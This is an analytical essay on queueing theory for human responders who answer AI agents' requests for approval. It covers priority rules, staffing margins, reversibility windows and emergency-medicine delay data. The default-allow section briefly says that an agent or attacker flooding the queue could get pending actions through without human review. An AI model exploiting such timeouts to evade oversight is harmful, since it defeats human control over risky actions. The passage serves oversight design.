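In the simplest model of a burst, requests arrive in batches. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles, where such batches are a concern. If batches of k requests arrive at random, service times are exponential and the number of responders is unlimited, the average number of people busy is still the offered load R. The variance, however, rises from R to R(k + 1)/2, because requests that arrive together tend to be in progress together. With a load of 100 and batches of ten, the standard deviation is 23 instead of 10, so the same protection needs 23 spare responders instead of 10.

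If the batch size stays fixed, the margin still grows with the square root of the load. But if a common obstacle stops a fixed proportion of all agents, doubling the number of agents also doubles the batch size. The variance then grows with the square of the load, so the margin has to grow in proportion to the load.

Real arrivals often fall between these two cases. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, analysed calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. They divided the day into ten-minute periods and calculated the mean and variance of the number of calls in each. Independent arrivals would make the two equal, but the variance was larger, and it grew as a power of the mean. This pattern is Taylor's law, named after an ecologist who found it in animal populations. If the variance grows in proportion to the mean raised to the power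 1 + α, the staffing rule becomes

c = R + β × R^((1+α)/2).

With α = 0, this is the square-root rule. With α = 1, the margin is a fixed percentage of the load. The table applies the rule to a load of 100 with β = 1.

| α | Spare responders | Total responders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (square-root rule) | 10 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 132 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |

If α is 0.5 and a manager uses the square-root rule, the pool is 22 people short. With unlimited responders, more than 110 would be busy about 38% of the time, instead of the 16% the manager planned for. In simulations and a case study based on the 311 data, Hong and colleagues found that their rule outperformed the usual alternatives. The data came from human callers, and the value of α for agents' requests is unknown. An organisation could estimate it from its own logs by plotting the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the mean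 for each ten-minute period. The slope is 1 + α.

Taylor's law also limits how many responders pooling can save. Under the square-root rule, merging four teams that each have a load of 25 halves the total margin, from 20 spare responders to 10. If α is 0.5 for both the merged pool and each team, the margin falls by only 29%, from 45 to 32. If α is 1, merging does not reduce the margin.

Even a generous staffing margin will not cover an event like the San Francisco power failure, and staffing for one would leave most responders idle the rest of the time. Answering a question once for all the agents that share it takes fewer people. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer requests. Software that groups identical requests could also combine 40 agents' questions about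 one expired password into one.

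## Rules for deciding which request is answered first

Even with a fixed number of responders, an organisation can shorten the wait for the most important requests by changing the queue discipline, the rule for which request is answered next. Under first come, first served, an agent asking about a column heading and an agent asking about a suspicious payment wait equally long on average. Under strict priority, responders take urgent requests before routine ones, and answer requests of the same class in order of arrival. If an urgent request arrives while a responder is handling a routine one, the responder finishes the routine request first unless the rule allows interruption, in which case they switch at once and later resume where they left off.

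### What strict priority does to waiting times

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, derived the mean wait for each priority class when new requests don't interrupt one already being answered. The paper's example is a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. The derivation needs only Little's law, and Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, set it out step by step.

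Suppose one responder handles both urgent and routine requests. Urgent requests take up a share ρ₁ of the responder's time and routine requests a share ρ₂, so the utilization is ρ = ρ₁ + ρ₂. Urgent requests wait W₁ on average, and routine requests wait W₂. W₀ is the average time a new request waits for the responder to finish the request in hand, counted as zero if the responder is free.

An urgent request waits for the request in hand and for the urgent ones ahead of it. By Little's law, those ahead take ρ₁W₁ to answer, so

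W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, and hence W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁).

A routine request waits for the request in hand, for the urgent and routine requests already in the queue, and for any urgent ones that arrive while it waits:

W₂ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂.

The first two terms add up to W₁, so

W₂ = W₁ / (1 − ρ).

The responder from the earlier example receives 8 requests an hour and needs an average of 6 minutes for each, so the responder is busy 80% of the time and ρ is 0.8. If 10% of requests are urgent, ρ₁ is 0.08. A busy responder needs another 6 minutes on average to finish the current request, so W₀ is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 minutes. Urgent requests then wait an average of 4.8/0.92, or 5.2 minutes, and routine ones wait 5.2/0.2, or 26.1 minutes. Under first come, first served, all requests would wait an average of 24 minutes. Answering urgent requests first therefore shortens their wait by almost 19 minutes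 and lengthens the wait for routine ones by about 2 minutes.

The table adds the version with interruption. Its times run until the answer is complete, because an interrupted request also waits after the responder has started on it.

| Rule | Urgent: mean time to answer | Routine: mean time to answer | Urgent requests that wait over 10 minutes for a responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 57% |
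| Priority without interruption | 11.2 minutes | 32.1 minutes | 17% |
| Priority with interruption | 6.5 minutes | 32.6 minutes | 2% |

Letting urgent requests interrupt routine ones removes most of the remaining wait for urgent requests, because they now wait only for each other. Each routine request takes about half a minute longer.

Priority matters much less in a pool that has spare people. Cobham also solved the case of several responders with exponential service times. In the ten-person pool with 80 requests an hour, where the average wait is 74 seconds, urgent requests would wait 16 seconds and routine ones 80. Sorting the queue would therefore save less than a minute per urgent request, which may not be worth the trouble.

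### The conservation law

In the one-responder example, the urgent tenth of requests wait 5.2 minutes on average and the routine ones wait 26.1. The average over all requests is still 24 minutes because priority moves waiting time from urgent requests to routine ones without reducing the total.

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that this holds generally. Multiply each class's mean wait by the share of time it fills, and the sum is the same for every queue discipline the law covers:

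ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = constant.

In the example, 0.08 × 5.2 + 0.72 × 26.1 comes to 19.2, the same as 0.8 × 24. The proof uses the total work left to do, measured in minutes of the responder's time. This total rises when a request arrives and falls by one minute per minute while the responder is busy, so it doesn't depend on the order in which requests are answered. By Little's law, the part of the total that belongs to waiting requests equals the sum above, so that sum doesn't depend on the order either.

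*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists the conditions under which the law holds. No responder may be idle while a request waits, the order of answering must not affect when requests arrive or how long they take, and answers must not be interrupted. Agents can break the second condition, since they may withdraw questions and send no new ones while paused. With a handful of agents and one responder, the order of answering therefore changes what arrives next, so the law is only approximate.

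Interruption can break the law, and whether it raises or lowers the average time to answer depends on how answer times vary. If every answer takes exactly 6 minutes, a half-finished request needs only 3 more, so putting it aside for a new one raises the average. If some requests turn out to be very long, a request that has already taken a while may need more time than a new one, and switching can lower the average. *A conservation law for single-server queues and its applications* proves that, among rules that don't use the time each request still needs, first come, first served gives the lowest mean time in the system when part-finished requests need less time on average than new ones, and the highest when they need more. With exponential answer times, part-finished and new requests need the same time on average, so the average in the table stays at 30 minutes even with interruption.

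### Short requests first

The conservation law weights each class's wait by the responder time it uses, so requests that take longer count for more. The unweighted average wait can therefore fall a lot if short requests go first. Moving a one-minute approval ahead of a 51-minute review shortens the approval's wait by 51 minutes and lengthens the review's by one.

With the earlier mix of nine approvals to every review, the mean wait under first come, first served was 87 minutes. If approvals go first but don't interrupt a review already under way, approvals wait 20 minutes and reviews wait 99, so the mean drops to 28 minutes. Reviews wait 12 minutes longer than before, a small addition to a task that takes 51 minutes.

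*Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's results, soon after he published them, to a repair shop that takes the shortest job first. The lecture notes *The M/G/1 priority system* calculate the effect of this rule for exponential service times. At 80% utilization, the mean wait falls from 4 service times under first-come, first-served to 1.88, or from 24 minutes to about 11 if requests average six minutes. At 95% utilization, it falls from 19 service times to 5.26, and more than 95% of requests wait less than they would under first-come, first-served. The few long requests wait longer. At 80% utilization, a request that needs 30 minutes waits an average of 89 minutes instead of 24.

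Letting approvals interrupt reviews can overload the responder if resuming a review takes time. If resuming took no time, approvals would wait about 4 seconds, and reviews would take 157 minutes from arrival to answer instead of 150. But each 51-minute review would be interrupted about six times. If the responder needs three minutes to find their place after each interruption, reviews take up 55 minutes of every hour and approvals another 7, so the queue grows without limit. *The M/G/1 priority system* notes that interrupting a machine can mean extra setup or a ruined product, while switching may be fairly easy where capacity is mainly labour. Interrupting a person halfway through reviewing an agent's 900-line code change is probably more like interrupting a machine.

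### Delay cost per minute of responder time

Requests differ in how long they take to answer and in their delay cost, which is the harm caused by keeping them waiting. The c-mu rule accounts for both by serving the request with the highest c × μ, where c is the delay cost per minute and μ (mu) is the rate at which a responder can answer such requests, or 1 divided by the service time. This is the request with the highest delay cost per minute of responder time.

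The proof for a batch of waiting requests compares two neighbours in the queue. Suppose A needs a minutes of the responder's time and has a delay cost of c_A per minute, and B needs b minutes and costs c_B. Swapping them makes no difference to any other request, because the pair occupies the responder for a + b minutes either way. If A goes first, the answers come after a and a + b minutes, and the cost is c_A × a + c_B × (a + b). If B goes first, it is c_B × b + c_A × (a + b). The first is smaller if c_B × a is less than c_A × b, which is the same as

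c_A / a > c_B / b.

Whenever a request is directly behind one with a lower delay cost per minute of work, swapping the two reduces the total delay cost. Any order that doesn't rank requests from highest to lowest on this measure contains such a pair, and repeated swaps lead to the ranked order, which must therefore have the lowest total. For a fixed batch of requests, this is called Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper. Wang and colleagues note that it determines the order of agents' questions when only the person can answer them and the agents have no other work to do. In their model, every question takes one period of the person's time, so the rule reduces to answering the question with the highest delay cost first.

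Ranking requests by delay cost per minute of responder time can put a moderately urgent request ahead of a very urgent one. Suppose an agent repairing a broken data import needs someone to review its plan, which takes 30 minutes, and the outage costs $12 a minute. Another agent wants permission to restart a report that a few colleagues are waiting for. That takes 2 minutes to check, and the delay costs $3 a minute. The import's delay cost per minute of responder time is $0.40, against $1.50 for the report, so the report goes first. The total delay cost is then 2 × $3 + 32 × $12, or $390. If the import went first, the total would be 30 × $12 + 32 × $3, or $456. The import would go first only if its outage cost more than $45 a minute.

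When requests keep arriving, the conservation law gives a short argument for the same rule. The total delay cost per hour is the sum of λcW over the classes, where λ is the arrival rate. Since ρ is λ times the service time S, this equals the sum of (c/S) × ρW. The conservation law fixes the total of the ρW terms, so the delay cost is lowest when as little of that total as possible falls on the class with the highest c/S. Giving that class strict priority does this. The rule is also optimal for a single responder who may interrupt one request to answer another, if service times are exponential, as Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*.

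If urgent requests in the running example have ten times the delay cost of routine ones and the same service time, priority without interruption cuts the total delay cost by 37% without changing the average wait. The rule depends only on the order in which the classes rank, not on the arrival rates or the exact costs. An organisation unsure whether a stalled payment costs 8 or 15 times as much as a stalled report would put them in the same order either way.

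### Delay costs that rise with time

The c-mu rule assumes that every minute of waiting does the same harm. Many agents' requests don't fit this. An agent with 40 minutes of other work loses no time during the first 40 minutes of waiting, but loses every minute after that. A customer waiting for an agent to settle a refund may hardly notice the first few minutes and be furious after an hour.

Van Mieghem (1995), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, extended the c-mu rule to requests whose cost per minute of delay rises as they wait. For the oldest waiting request in each class, the generalized c-mu rule multiplies the cost of the next minute of delay by μ, the rate at which the responder can answer requests of that class. The responder serves the class with the highest result. Suppose a paused coding task costs $1 for every minute of delay, while a refund's cost per minute of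 delay starts at zero and rises by 10 cents every minute. If both take 6 minutes to answer, the refund moves ahead of a coding question once it has waited 10 minutes. If the refund takes only 2 minutes, it moves ahead after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Requests like the refund gain rank as they age, which also helps prevent starvation.

Van Mieghem proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal in heavy traffic, meaning that its cost approaches the lowest possible as utilization nears 100%. The proof requires delay costs that never fall as a request ages, but it covers general patterns of arrivals and service times and several identical responders. The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary loads. According to *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited*, the rule is close to optimal for pools of several responders near full capacity but can be improved on in normal conditions.

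### One operator and many robots

Robotics researchers studied a version of this problem before people began to run groups of software agents. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider a fleet of delivery robots that travel through a city from waypoint to waypoint. At each step a robot may move on, stay where it is or get stuck. A stuck robot stays stuck until a human operator takes over. Operators can also steer a robot that is still running, to speed it up or keep it out of trouble, so they have more robots to choose from than they would in a queue of requests.

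In principle, a computer could find the best assignment of operators for every combination of robot states, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a restless bandit, a model of choosing among several processes that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. They use a method that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which places a hypothetical charge on each step of an operator's time. Helping a robot in a given state is worthwhile if the charge is low and not if it is high, and the robot's Whittle index is the charge at which helping and not helping are equally good. The operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices. For a request with a constant delay cost in a queue, Li and colleagues derive an index of c × μ, so the c-mu rule is a special case of their version of the method.

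The index exists only if the robot satisfies a condition called indexability, meaning that if the robot is better left alone in some state at one charge, it is also better left alone in that state at any higher charge. Dahiya and colleagues proved that this condition always holds for robots that work properly but can't tell how to proceed, which is the type of fault most like an agent's question. For faults in which the operator has to reset the robot, the condition holds if the robot doesn't get stuck too often and the operator's help succeeds often enough.

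In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, small enough to compute the optimum, the index policy did at most 13 percent worse than the optimum. In larger fleets it beat three simpler rules. The worst sent operators to stuck robots at random, which is roughly what happens when people answer requests without ranking them. With nine robots and three operators, the index policy took under two microseconds to choose, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute. A manager can add a robot without recalculating the indices of the others.

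These results come from simulated robots whose chances of getting stuck and of recovering were known exactly. The model assumes that robots get stuck independently, which isn't true in cases like the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of Waymo's cars met the same obstacle. It also assumes that all operators are equally good and can switch between robots without any penalty, although a person switching between agents has to read each one's history.

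Wang and colleagues describe two later studies. Cai and others (2022) scheduled help for robots that can finish tasks alone but work faster with help, assuming that the length of each task is known. Costen and others (2024) designed a bidding system in which robots compete for shared help, and which also considers how much each assignment would reveal about an operator's performance. Wang and colleagues proved that no score computed separately for each task is optimal when agents can also search for the answer, so the scores used for robots can't simply be carried over to agents that look things up while they wait.

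### When these rules stop being optimal

The generalized c-mu rule can do badly with deadlines. Li and colleagues give the example of requests where delay does no harm until a deadline and a great deal afterwards. Because another minute of delay does no harm before the deadline, the rule ranks these requests last and starts on them too late. Similarly, if an agent has 40 minutes of other work, the rule gives its question no priority until that work runs out.

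Li and colleagues derived an index that uses a request's expected delay cost after a further random time, rather than at its present age. The average of this look-ahead is the time to answer if the responder handled only that class of request. Suppose the deadline requests are the urgent 10% in the running example, so the average look-ahead is 6.5 minutes. If a missed deadline costs $20 a minute and every other request costs $1 a minute, a deadline request takes priority about 20 minutes before its deadline. If deadline requests were half of all requests, that would rise to about 30 minutes.

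In hundreds of simulations by Li and colleagues, with one responder who could interrupt work on a request, this index always matched or beat every other rule tested. It still isn't optimal. If two classes have the same service time and the same rising delay cost but one arrives more often, the best rule is first come, first served, but the index favours the more frequent class because it uses a longer look-ahead for it. For delay costs that rise smoothly, the index and the generalized c-mu rule gave almost the same results in one experiment with two classes, so the extra calculation is useful mainly for deadlines.

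All these rules also assume that the responder knows roughly how long an answer will take, though getting the average right for each class matters less than it sounds. *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) proves that the generalized rule keeps its heavy-traffic guarantee when the model of the queue is uncertain, whether or not answers can be interrupted. *Dynamic Scheduling for Markov Modulated Single-server Multiclass Queueing Systems in Heavy Traffic* (2012) covers service rates that change at random over time, and finds that ranking by their averages is enough under certain conditions.

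Neither result helps when a request that looks like an approval turns out to be a review. A responder who can't tell them apart can spend one minute on each new request, set aside whatever isn't finished, and return to it when no new request is waiting. In the mixture of approvals and reviews, approvals would then wait about 19 minutes, slightly less than the 20 minutes they wait if the responder knows which is which. The reviews are worse off, because the responder has to open each one twice.

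When a harm happens once and can't be undone, the delay cost falls to zero afterward, which breaks the assumption that costs never fall with age. Suppose three agents have each prepared a fraudulent payment that will leave the account in 10 minutes unless someone stops it. One is for $50,000 and takes 6 minutes to check, and the other two are for $40,000 each and take 5 minutes apiece. Checking the largest payment first saves the most money per minute of responder time ($8,333 against $8,000), but the second check then ends after 11 minutes, too late to stop another payment. Checking the two smaller payments saves $80,000. The best choice depends on which requests fit together into the available time, which no ranking of single requests can capture.

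The rules minimise average cost, so they can give too little priority to requests that carry a small risk of catastrophic harm. A one in 10,000 chance per minute of losing $1 million has an average cost of $100 a minute, so the c-mu rule ranks it level with a certain loss of $100 a minute. A company that would be bankrupted by losing $1 million shouldn't treat the two as equal. Giving such requests top priority regardless of their c × μ helps, but they may still have to wait. In the running example, 17% of urgent requests waited more than 10 minutes when the responder finished the current request first. If the harm could happen within those minutes, the agent has to hold the action until someone answers, so that a late answer only delays the work.

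## Urgent requests stuck behind routine ones, and routine ones never answered

Putting urgent requests first can still leave some of them waiting a long time. It can also leave routine requests waiting indefinitely, which queueing theorists call starvation. Fixing either problem tends to make the other worse.

### How an urgent request gets stuck

Strict priority can't help an urgent request that arrives just after the responder has begun a long task. In the earlier mixture of one-minute approvals and 51-minute reviews, a responder who is busy 80% of the time spends 68% of their total time on reviews. An urgent request that arrives during a review waits an average of 25.5 minutes for the review to finish. Across all urgent requests, including those that arrive when the responder is free, the mean wait is about 17 minutes, even with no other urgent requests ahead.

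Interrupting the review would remove this wait, but resuming it takes time, so it is often more efficient to divide the review into self-contained parts. If the responder checks the queue after each of three 17-minute parts, the mean wait falls to about 6 minutes.

In a pool, an urgent request may also find every responder busy. In the ten-person pool with 80 six-minute requests an hour, this happens 41% of the time. The organisation could keep one responder in reserve by starting a routine request only when at least two people are free. Once nine are busy, only urgent requests can occupy the tenth. If 8 of the 80 requests are urgent, these arrive at 8 an hour while ten busy responders finish 100 an hour, so all ten are busy for only 8% of the time that nine or more are:

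P(urgent request waits) = P(nine or more busy) × λ₁/(cμ) = 64% × 8% = 5%.

Here λ₁ is the arrival rate of urgent requests. The reserve cuts their mean wait from 16 seconds to 2, but raises the mean wait for routine requests from 80 seconds to 3.8 minutes. It is worth having only if a minute of delay does at least about 95 times as much harm to an urgent request as to a routine one. It also cuts the number of routine requests the pool can handle from 92 an hour to about 83. The reserve saves urgent requests more time when reviews are long, because a request that finds everyone busy then waits longer.

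A request can also become urgent while it waits. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, note that hospitals often have no automatic way to move up a patient whose condition worsens, and may rely on the patient to speak up. Rizer and others studied more than 173,000 admissions to five American hospitals, according to *Corridor care and boarding harm*, a 2026 review on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's. Of the patients waiting in the emergency department for a bed, 3.6% soon needed a higher level of care. Within 28 days, 13.0% of these patients died, compared with 3.9% of the rest.

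The remedy is to re-rank waiting requests at regular intervals. With a check every T minutes, a request that becomes urgent at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. Reading 16 waiting requests at 30 seconds each takes 8 minutes, so an hourly check uses 13% of one responder's time, and any urgent request that arrives during the check has to wait until it ends. Software can do some of the re-ranking without a responder, because the time when a request will become urgent is often predictable, such as 20 minutes before a payment leaves the account.

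### When more requests arrive than people can answer

Suppose one responder can answer 10 requests an hour and 12 arrive each hour, half of them urgent. Under strict priority, the responder is always busy, so a new urgent request waits 6 minutes on average for the current request to finish. Urgent requests fill 60% of the responder's time, so by Cobham's formula their mean wait, including time behind other urgent requests, is 6/(1 − 0.6), or 15 minutes.

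The responder has time left for only 4 routine requests an hour, but 6 arrive, so the routine backlog grows by 2 an hour. After eight hours, 16 routine requests are waiting, and the responder is answering ones that came in 2 hours and 40 minutes earlier. That wait keeps growing as long as the overload continues. If urgent requests alone exceeded 10 an hour, the responder would eventually stop reaching routine ones.

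Overloads usually end, but the backlog takes time to clear. If arrivals fell to 8 an hour after those eight hours, the responder could reduce the backlog by 2 requests an hour and would need about another eight hours to catch up.

### Priority that grows with waiting time

*A delay dependent queue discipline* (Kleinrock, 1964) proposed a rule under which every request starts with zero priority and gains it steadily as it waits, at a rate set by its class. A free responder takes the request with the highest priority. *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2014) gave the rule its current name.

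Suppose urgent requests gain 4 points a minute and routine ones gain 1. An urgent request that arrives when a routine one has waited 30 minutes will catch up 10 minutes later, when both have 40 points, and then move ahead. An urgent request that arrives during the last quarter of a routine one's wait can't catch up before the routine one is answered. Urgent requests therefore can't delay a routine one indefinitely, as long as the responder can keep up with the total load.

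The mean waits follow from this. Let r be the routine rate divided by the urgent rate, here 1/4, and let W_F be the mean wait under first come, first served. A routine request waits for all the work already in the queue, which takes W_F on average, and for the urgent requests that arrive during the first 1 − r of its wait. Urgent requests fill a share ρ₁ of the responder's time, so

W₂ = W_F + ρ₁(1 − r)W₂, and hence W₂ = W_F / (1 − ρ₁(1 − r)).

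The conservation law then gives the urgent wait:

W₁ = (ρW_F − ρ₂W₂) / ρ₁.

These formulas hold only if the responder can keep up. Oz and colleagues worked out what happens otherwise, treating the requests as a continuous flow. If λ requests arrive each hour and the responder can answer μ, the backlog of class i grows each hour by

(λ − μ) × (λᵢ/bᵢ) / (sum of λⱼ/bⱼ over all classes),

where bᵢ is the rate at which the class gains priority. At 12 requests an hour and rates of 4 and 1, the urgent backlog grows by 0.4 an hour and the routine one by 1.6. The table applies both results to a responder who needs 6 minutes per request, with half the requests urgent.

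| Urgent rate divided by routine rate | Mean wait at 8 an hour: urgent | Mean wait at 8 an hour: routine | Added wait per hour of overload at 12 an hour: urgent | Added wait per hour of overload at 12 an hour: routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first come, first served) | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| 4 | 13.7 minutes | 34.3 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
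| 10 | 10.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 18.2 minutes |
| Strict priority | 8 minutes | 40 minutes | None (settles at 15 minutes) | 20 minutes |

At 8 requests an hour, a manager can choose any compromise between the first row and the last. Kleinrock showed that in any queue that doesn't grow without end, suitable rates can produce any ratio of mean waits from equal waits to the ratio under strict priority. Stanford and colleagues point out that strict priority may serve urgent classes better than their targets require while routine classes miss theirs. Many targets limit the share of long waits, for example by requiring that 90% of patients be seen within 30 minutes, so Stanford and colleagues derived the full distribution of waits for a single responder.

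The compromise fails at 12 requests an hour. With a ratio of 4, urgent requests wait about half an hour after eight hours of overload, and the wait is still rising. Oz and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the lowest class strictly below the others and letting priority accumulate only among the higher classes. Alternatively, the organisation can switch rules when the load rises. In their simulation of three classes, all three queues grew long under accumulating priority when the load jumped from 70% to 99.9% of capacity. After a switch to strict priority, only the lowest class kept a long queue.

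Oz and colleagues add that over short periods it can be hard to tell whether the load is just below or just above capacity. The table suggests switching to strict priority early. At 80% utilization, strict priority makes routine requests wait about 6 minutes longer than a ratio of 4 does, while keeping that ratio during an overload adds 4 minutes to urgent requests' wait for every hour the overload lasts.

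### Limiting the routine queue

A responder who can answer 10 requests an hour cannot keep up with 12, whatever order they are answered in. The organisation can turn away some routine requests as soon as they arrive. If at most 8 routine requests may wait and the responder answers about 4 of them an hour, those accepted wait about two hours, by Little's law. The organisation immediately refuses roughly 2 of the 6 routine requests that arrive each hour. Urgent requests still wait 15 minutes, provided the cap never applies to them.

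The refused agents can at least make other plans immediately. Oz and colleagues describe a similar limit that arises when patients can go elsewhere. If an answer is worth R and each hour of waiting reduces that value by C, patients stop joining the queue once the expected wait reaches R/C hours. A patient can go to a private clinic, but an agent's alternative may be to guess, so the cap needs a rule for what refused agents may do.

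### The reversibility window

The reversibility window is the time during which someone can still stop or undo an action before doing so becomes harder or more expensive. It may be minutes for a bank transfer, a month for a deleted file with a backup, and zero for an email. *SARC* uses this window as the time limit for a human decision. In its worked example, an agent wants to place an order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds and treats it as denied if nobody has decided by then.

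The 600 seconds in this example are a holding time, because there is nothing to undo until the agent places the order. The organisation could hold the order for an hour if the supplier's offer stayed open. It cannot choose the window for an action already under way, because that window depends on how fast the harm spreads.

*SARC* compares the window with the mean wait from the Erlang C formula, but defines the formula's arrival rate per agent. Responders receive requests from all agents, so if N agents each send λₑ requests an hour, the formula's arrival rate λ has to be N × λₑ.

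If 100 agents each send 0.8 requests an hour, the ten-person pool receives 80 requests an hour and the mean wait is 1.2 minutes. The formula uses this total rate. With the per-agent rate of 0.8 instead, it would predict almost no wait, even for 200 agents sending 160 requests an hour to people who can answer 100.

The mean wait is also the wrong figure to compare with the window, because it doesn't show how many requests wait longer than that. With the correct total, 1.5% of requests in the ten-person pool wait more than 10 minutes before anyone opens them. If the window also covers the time the responder spends answering, as it does in *SARC*, about 25% would still have no answer after 10 minutes, assuming answering times are exponential with a mean of 6 minutes. Stopping the clock when a responder opens the request avoids most of these refusals. Adding an eleventh responder would then cut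 the share that exceeds the window to about 0.2%.

*SARC* also suggests that agents escalate earlier if answers come too late. That helps if agents ask the same questions sooner, but it lengthens the queue if they ask more questions.

### Whether silence should mean no or yes

Under default-deny, an action doesn't go ahead if nobody answers in time. Under default-allow, it does. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead and L the loss if the system blocks a sound one. Denying costs less on average if

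p × H > (1 − p) × L.

Suppose 2% of large orders are wrong and cost €50,000 each, while blocking a sound order costs €400. If no one answers the agent's request, allowing the order costs €1,000 on average and denying it costs €392. If a wrong order cost only €1,000, allowing would cost €20 on average and denying would still cost €392.

The comparison leaves out the main objection to default-allow, made in *SARC*, that it removes human oversight exactly when the queue is overloaded. An agent that sends too many requests, or an attacker who makes agents do so, could get every pending action through without review. The probability p might also be higher during an overload, because a fault that triggers many requests at once may have corrupted the requested actions.

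Default-deny has drawbacks that *SARC* doesn't weigh. In its agent loop, the agent can look for another plan after a responder says no, but a timeout ends the whole run. A slow responder can therefore do more damage to sound work than a strict one.

Sometimes doing nothing causes the harm. An agent may ask permission to lock an account that a thief is emptying, or to shut down a pump that is flooding a building. Blocking a database change halfway through may leave the data unusable. During the San Francisco power failure, some stopped Waymo cars blocked others.

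For such actions, the default should be the step that is easiest to undo, and the organisation has to choose it in advance for each type of action. A temporary lock on the account does little harm if the agent was wrong, and a half-finished change can often be reversed. Without an answer, the agent should be able to take only that step. If it could choose which step counts as safe, the rule would amount to default-allow.

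### What waiting does to patients

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the harm done when agents' requests wait. Emergency medicine has the best data on delay. St Emlyn's summarises a 2022 study by Jones and others of 5.2 million patients admitted through England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. Deaths within 30 days began to rise, relative to the number expected for similar patients, once patients had waited 5 hours from arrival. Among those who waited 8 to 12 hours, there was one additional death for every 72 patients.

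The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people who visited an emergency department in 2021 and 2022, whether or not they were admitted, but excludes the most critical cases. Compared with a two-hour stay, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.1 times as high after three hours, 1.6 after six, 1.9 after nine and 2.1 after twelve.

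In both studies, longer stays go with more deaths, but the risk rises differently. In the study by Jones and others, it is flat for five hours and then rises in a roughly straight line. In the ONS analysis, it starts to rise after about two hours and rises more slowly later. This matters for ranking because the ONS pattern may break the generalized c-mu rule's condition that each extra minute of delay does at least as much harm as the one before.

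Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, studied the time patients spend waiting for a bed after assessment, which brings them no medical benefit. Using records from three English emergency departments between July 2023 and May 2025, they found that each additional four hours of waiting was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days. In a typical 25-bed department, each additional five waiting patients was associated with ambulance responses 7.9 minutes slower for Category 2 calls and 51.9 minutes slower for the less urgent Category 3 calls. Most of the extra delay fell on the less urgent calls, as it does under strict priority.

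These are associations, and hospitals don't assign waits at random. The sickest patients usually go first, which can make delay look harmless. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients admitted within four hours died more often than those who waited longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes* found no link between the delay before a doctor's first assessment and death in hospital, with or without correction for vital signs. Bias can also make delay look more harmful than it is. In *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, which covered 6,170 patients, a transfer that took more than four hours was associated with 44% higher 30-day mortality, but the patients who waited were already in poorer health. The study adjusted for the differences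 it had recorded. ONS had no data on crowding and says it can't tell whether long stays cause the deaths.

Waiting may also create more work. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), writing for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, report that each hour patients spent waiting for a bed was associated with 2.15 more hours in hospital afterwards, so delay may use up the beds that patients are waiting for.

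A much weaker effect would be enough to overload a person answering agents. Suppose each hour a request waits adds one minute to the time needed to answer it, because the responder has to check what has changed. With 8 six-minute requests an hour, the mean wait starts at 24 minutes. That adds 24 seconds to each answer, which raises the mean wait to 37 minutes and lengthens the answers again. The mean wait then rises to about 50 minutes, then 70, and keeps growing.

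Patient deaths are no guide to the size of the harm from delayed answers to agents, but they suggest a pattern to look for, such as harm that rises after an initial safe period. An organisation can look for this pattern in its own records, but simply comparing fast answers with slow ones can mislead. If its ranking works, the most dangerous requests get the fastest answers and may well have the worst outcomes. A fairer comparison uses requests of the same type and urgency that waited for different lengths of time only because the queue happened to be short or long when they arrived.

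## How emergency medicine grades urgency

Priority rules work only if somebody can tell an urgent request from a routine one. Emergency departments must make this distinction for every patient, usually before test results are available. They call this triage, and many use an acuity scale, a fixed set of urgency grades with criteria for each.

### The Emergency Severity Index, decision by decision

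Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, two American emergency physicians, devised the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The index has five levels, and level 1 is the most urgent. A triage nurse makes up to four decisions in a fixed order.

In decision A, the nurse considers whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug. Patients who do are level 1, for example because they are unresponsive or have no pulse. Tests don't count as interventions, so a stable patient who needs an urgent brain scan for a stroke isn't level 1.

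In decision B, the nurse judges whether the patient is likely to deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. Any of these can put the patient in level 2. Level 2 cases include chest pain that suggests a heart attack, a fever during chemotherapy and active suicidal intent. Nurses should consider level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, but the rating alone doesn't determine the level.

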